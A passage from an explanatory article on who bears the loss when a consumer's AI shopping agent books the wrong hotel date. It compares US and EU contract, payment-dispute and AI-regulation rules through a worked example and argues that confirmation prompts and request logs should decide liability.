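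The CMA's accompanying research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), also considers agents that work for consumers, such as a service that finds deals, switches suppliers and makes purchases. It suggests safeguards including mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, detailed logs and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. These are examples of good practice and create neither a new legal duty to confirm every purchase nor a rule about who pays.

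The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as some used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. An ordinary agent that books hotels isn't on that list, and the oversight duty wouldn't apply to it merely because it can spend money. Chargeflow, a company that sells software for handling payment disputes, says the rules for the listed uses begin to apply on 2 December 2027, following a delay adopted this year.

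### One wrong night under both systems

Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a hotel room for 16 May, but it books 17 May at a non-refundable price of 120 in the local currency. She notices the mistake that evening. The hotel's page showed the date correctly, and nobody had planted instructions to mislead the agent. The table compares the likely results if she lives and books in the United States or in the EU.

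| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a contract? | Probably, because her software can make one | Probably, if the order button was clear |
| Does an error rule release her? | Not UETA's rule for individuals, and general mistake law probably won't | Perhaps, under national law, possibly with compensation to the hotel |
| Can she change her mind? | No general right | No, because the room is for a fixed date |
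| Must the bank refund her? | Probably not for a debit payment, and a credit card dispute is uncertain | Probably not if she authenticated the payment |
| Can she claim from the agent's provider? | Depends on its terms and state law | Depends on its terms and national law |

Ana probably loses 120 in both systems unless the hotel moves the booking or the provider compensates her. She should ask the hotel first, since it may agree to change the date while it can still sell the room for the 17th.

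If the button was marked "complete booking", she might not have to pay at all in the EU, though the label would probably make no difference in the United States. Her claim against the provider would be stronger if her written request named 16 May and the agent booked without asking, and weaker if a prompt clearly showed 17 May and she approved it. She should therefore save her request, the prompt and any log of the agent's actions.

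### Who should bear the loss?

Making the user pay for an agent's mistakes is simple and lets hotels rely on the orders they receive. Users choose their agents and benefit from them, and a hotel can't see what a guest told an agent. Hotels also charge less for non-refundable rooms because the guest accepts the risk of needing to change. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, warned in a January 2026 white paper that consumers, not their banks, may be liable for costly mistakes by their agents. It described this as a consequence of existing law and did not call for immediate new regulation.

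The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming, But Regulation Meant for Humans Will Slow It* (2026) recommends that the CFPB update Regulation E instead. It argues that consumers would otherwise lose their usual right to dispute a payment when an agent buys the wrong item or accepts an obviously mistaken price. By November 2026, Chargeflow had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents.

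A right to dispute the payment doesn't determine who ultimately bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine expects dissatisfied users to seek refunds through their card companies, which would create costs for card issuers, sellers and sellers' banks. It is reasonable to expect sellers to pay when their page was misleading or they ignored a mismatch they had agreed to check for. The comments to UETA similarly place the risk on the party best able to avoid the error. But a hotel that accurately displayed the date and kept the room free could have done little to prevent Ana's loss.

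The provider is often better placed than the user to prevent a mistake. It can test the agent, compare the booking with the request and decide when to ask. In the earlier example of a $900 fare, asking first more than halved the average loss from mistakes, even counting the user's time. Having to cover those losses would give the provider a financial reason to ask, since it would otherwise save money by skipping the check and leaving the losses with users.

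If providers had to pay for every mistaken transaction, some users would claim that an agent had misunderstood them when they had changed their plans, and providers might raise prices or refuse to make non-refundable bookings. A reliable record of the original request would reduce such disputes. It would support making the provider pay when the agent departed from a clear instruction, and the user pay when the agent followed it.

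A confirmation should shift the loss to the user only if the prompt showed the detail that was wrong. If Ana approved "Hotel Aurora, 17 May", it is fair to expect that she noticed the date. But if the prompt read "Complete your booking", her click is poor evidence that she accepted the wrong night, and letting the provider rely on it would reward vague prompts.
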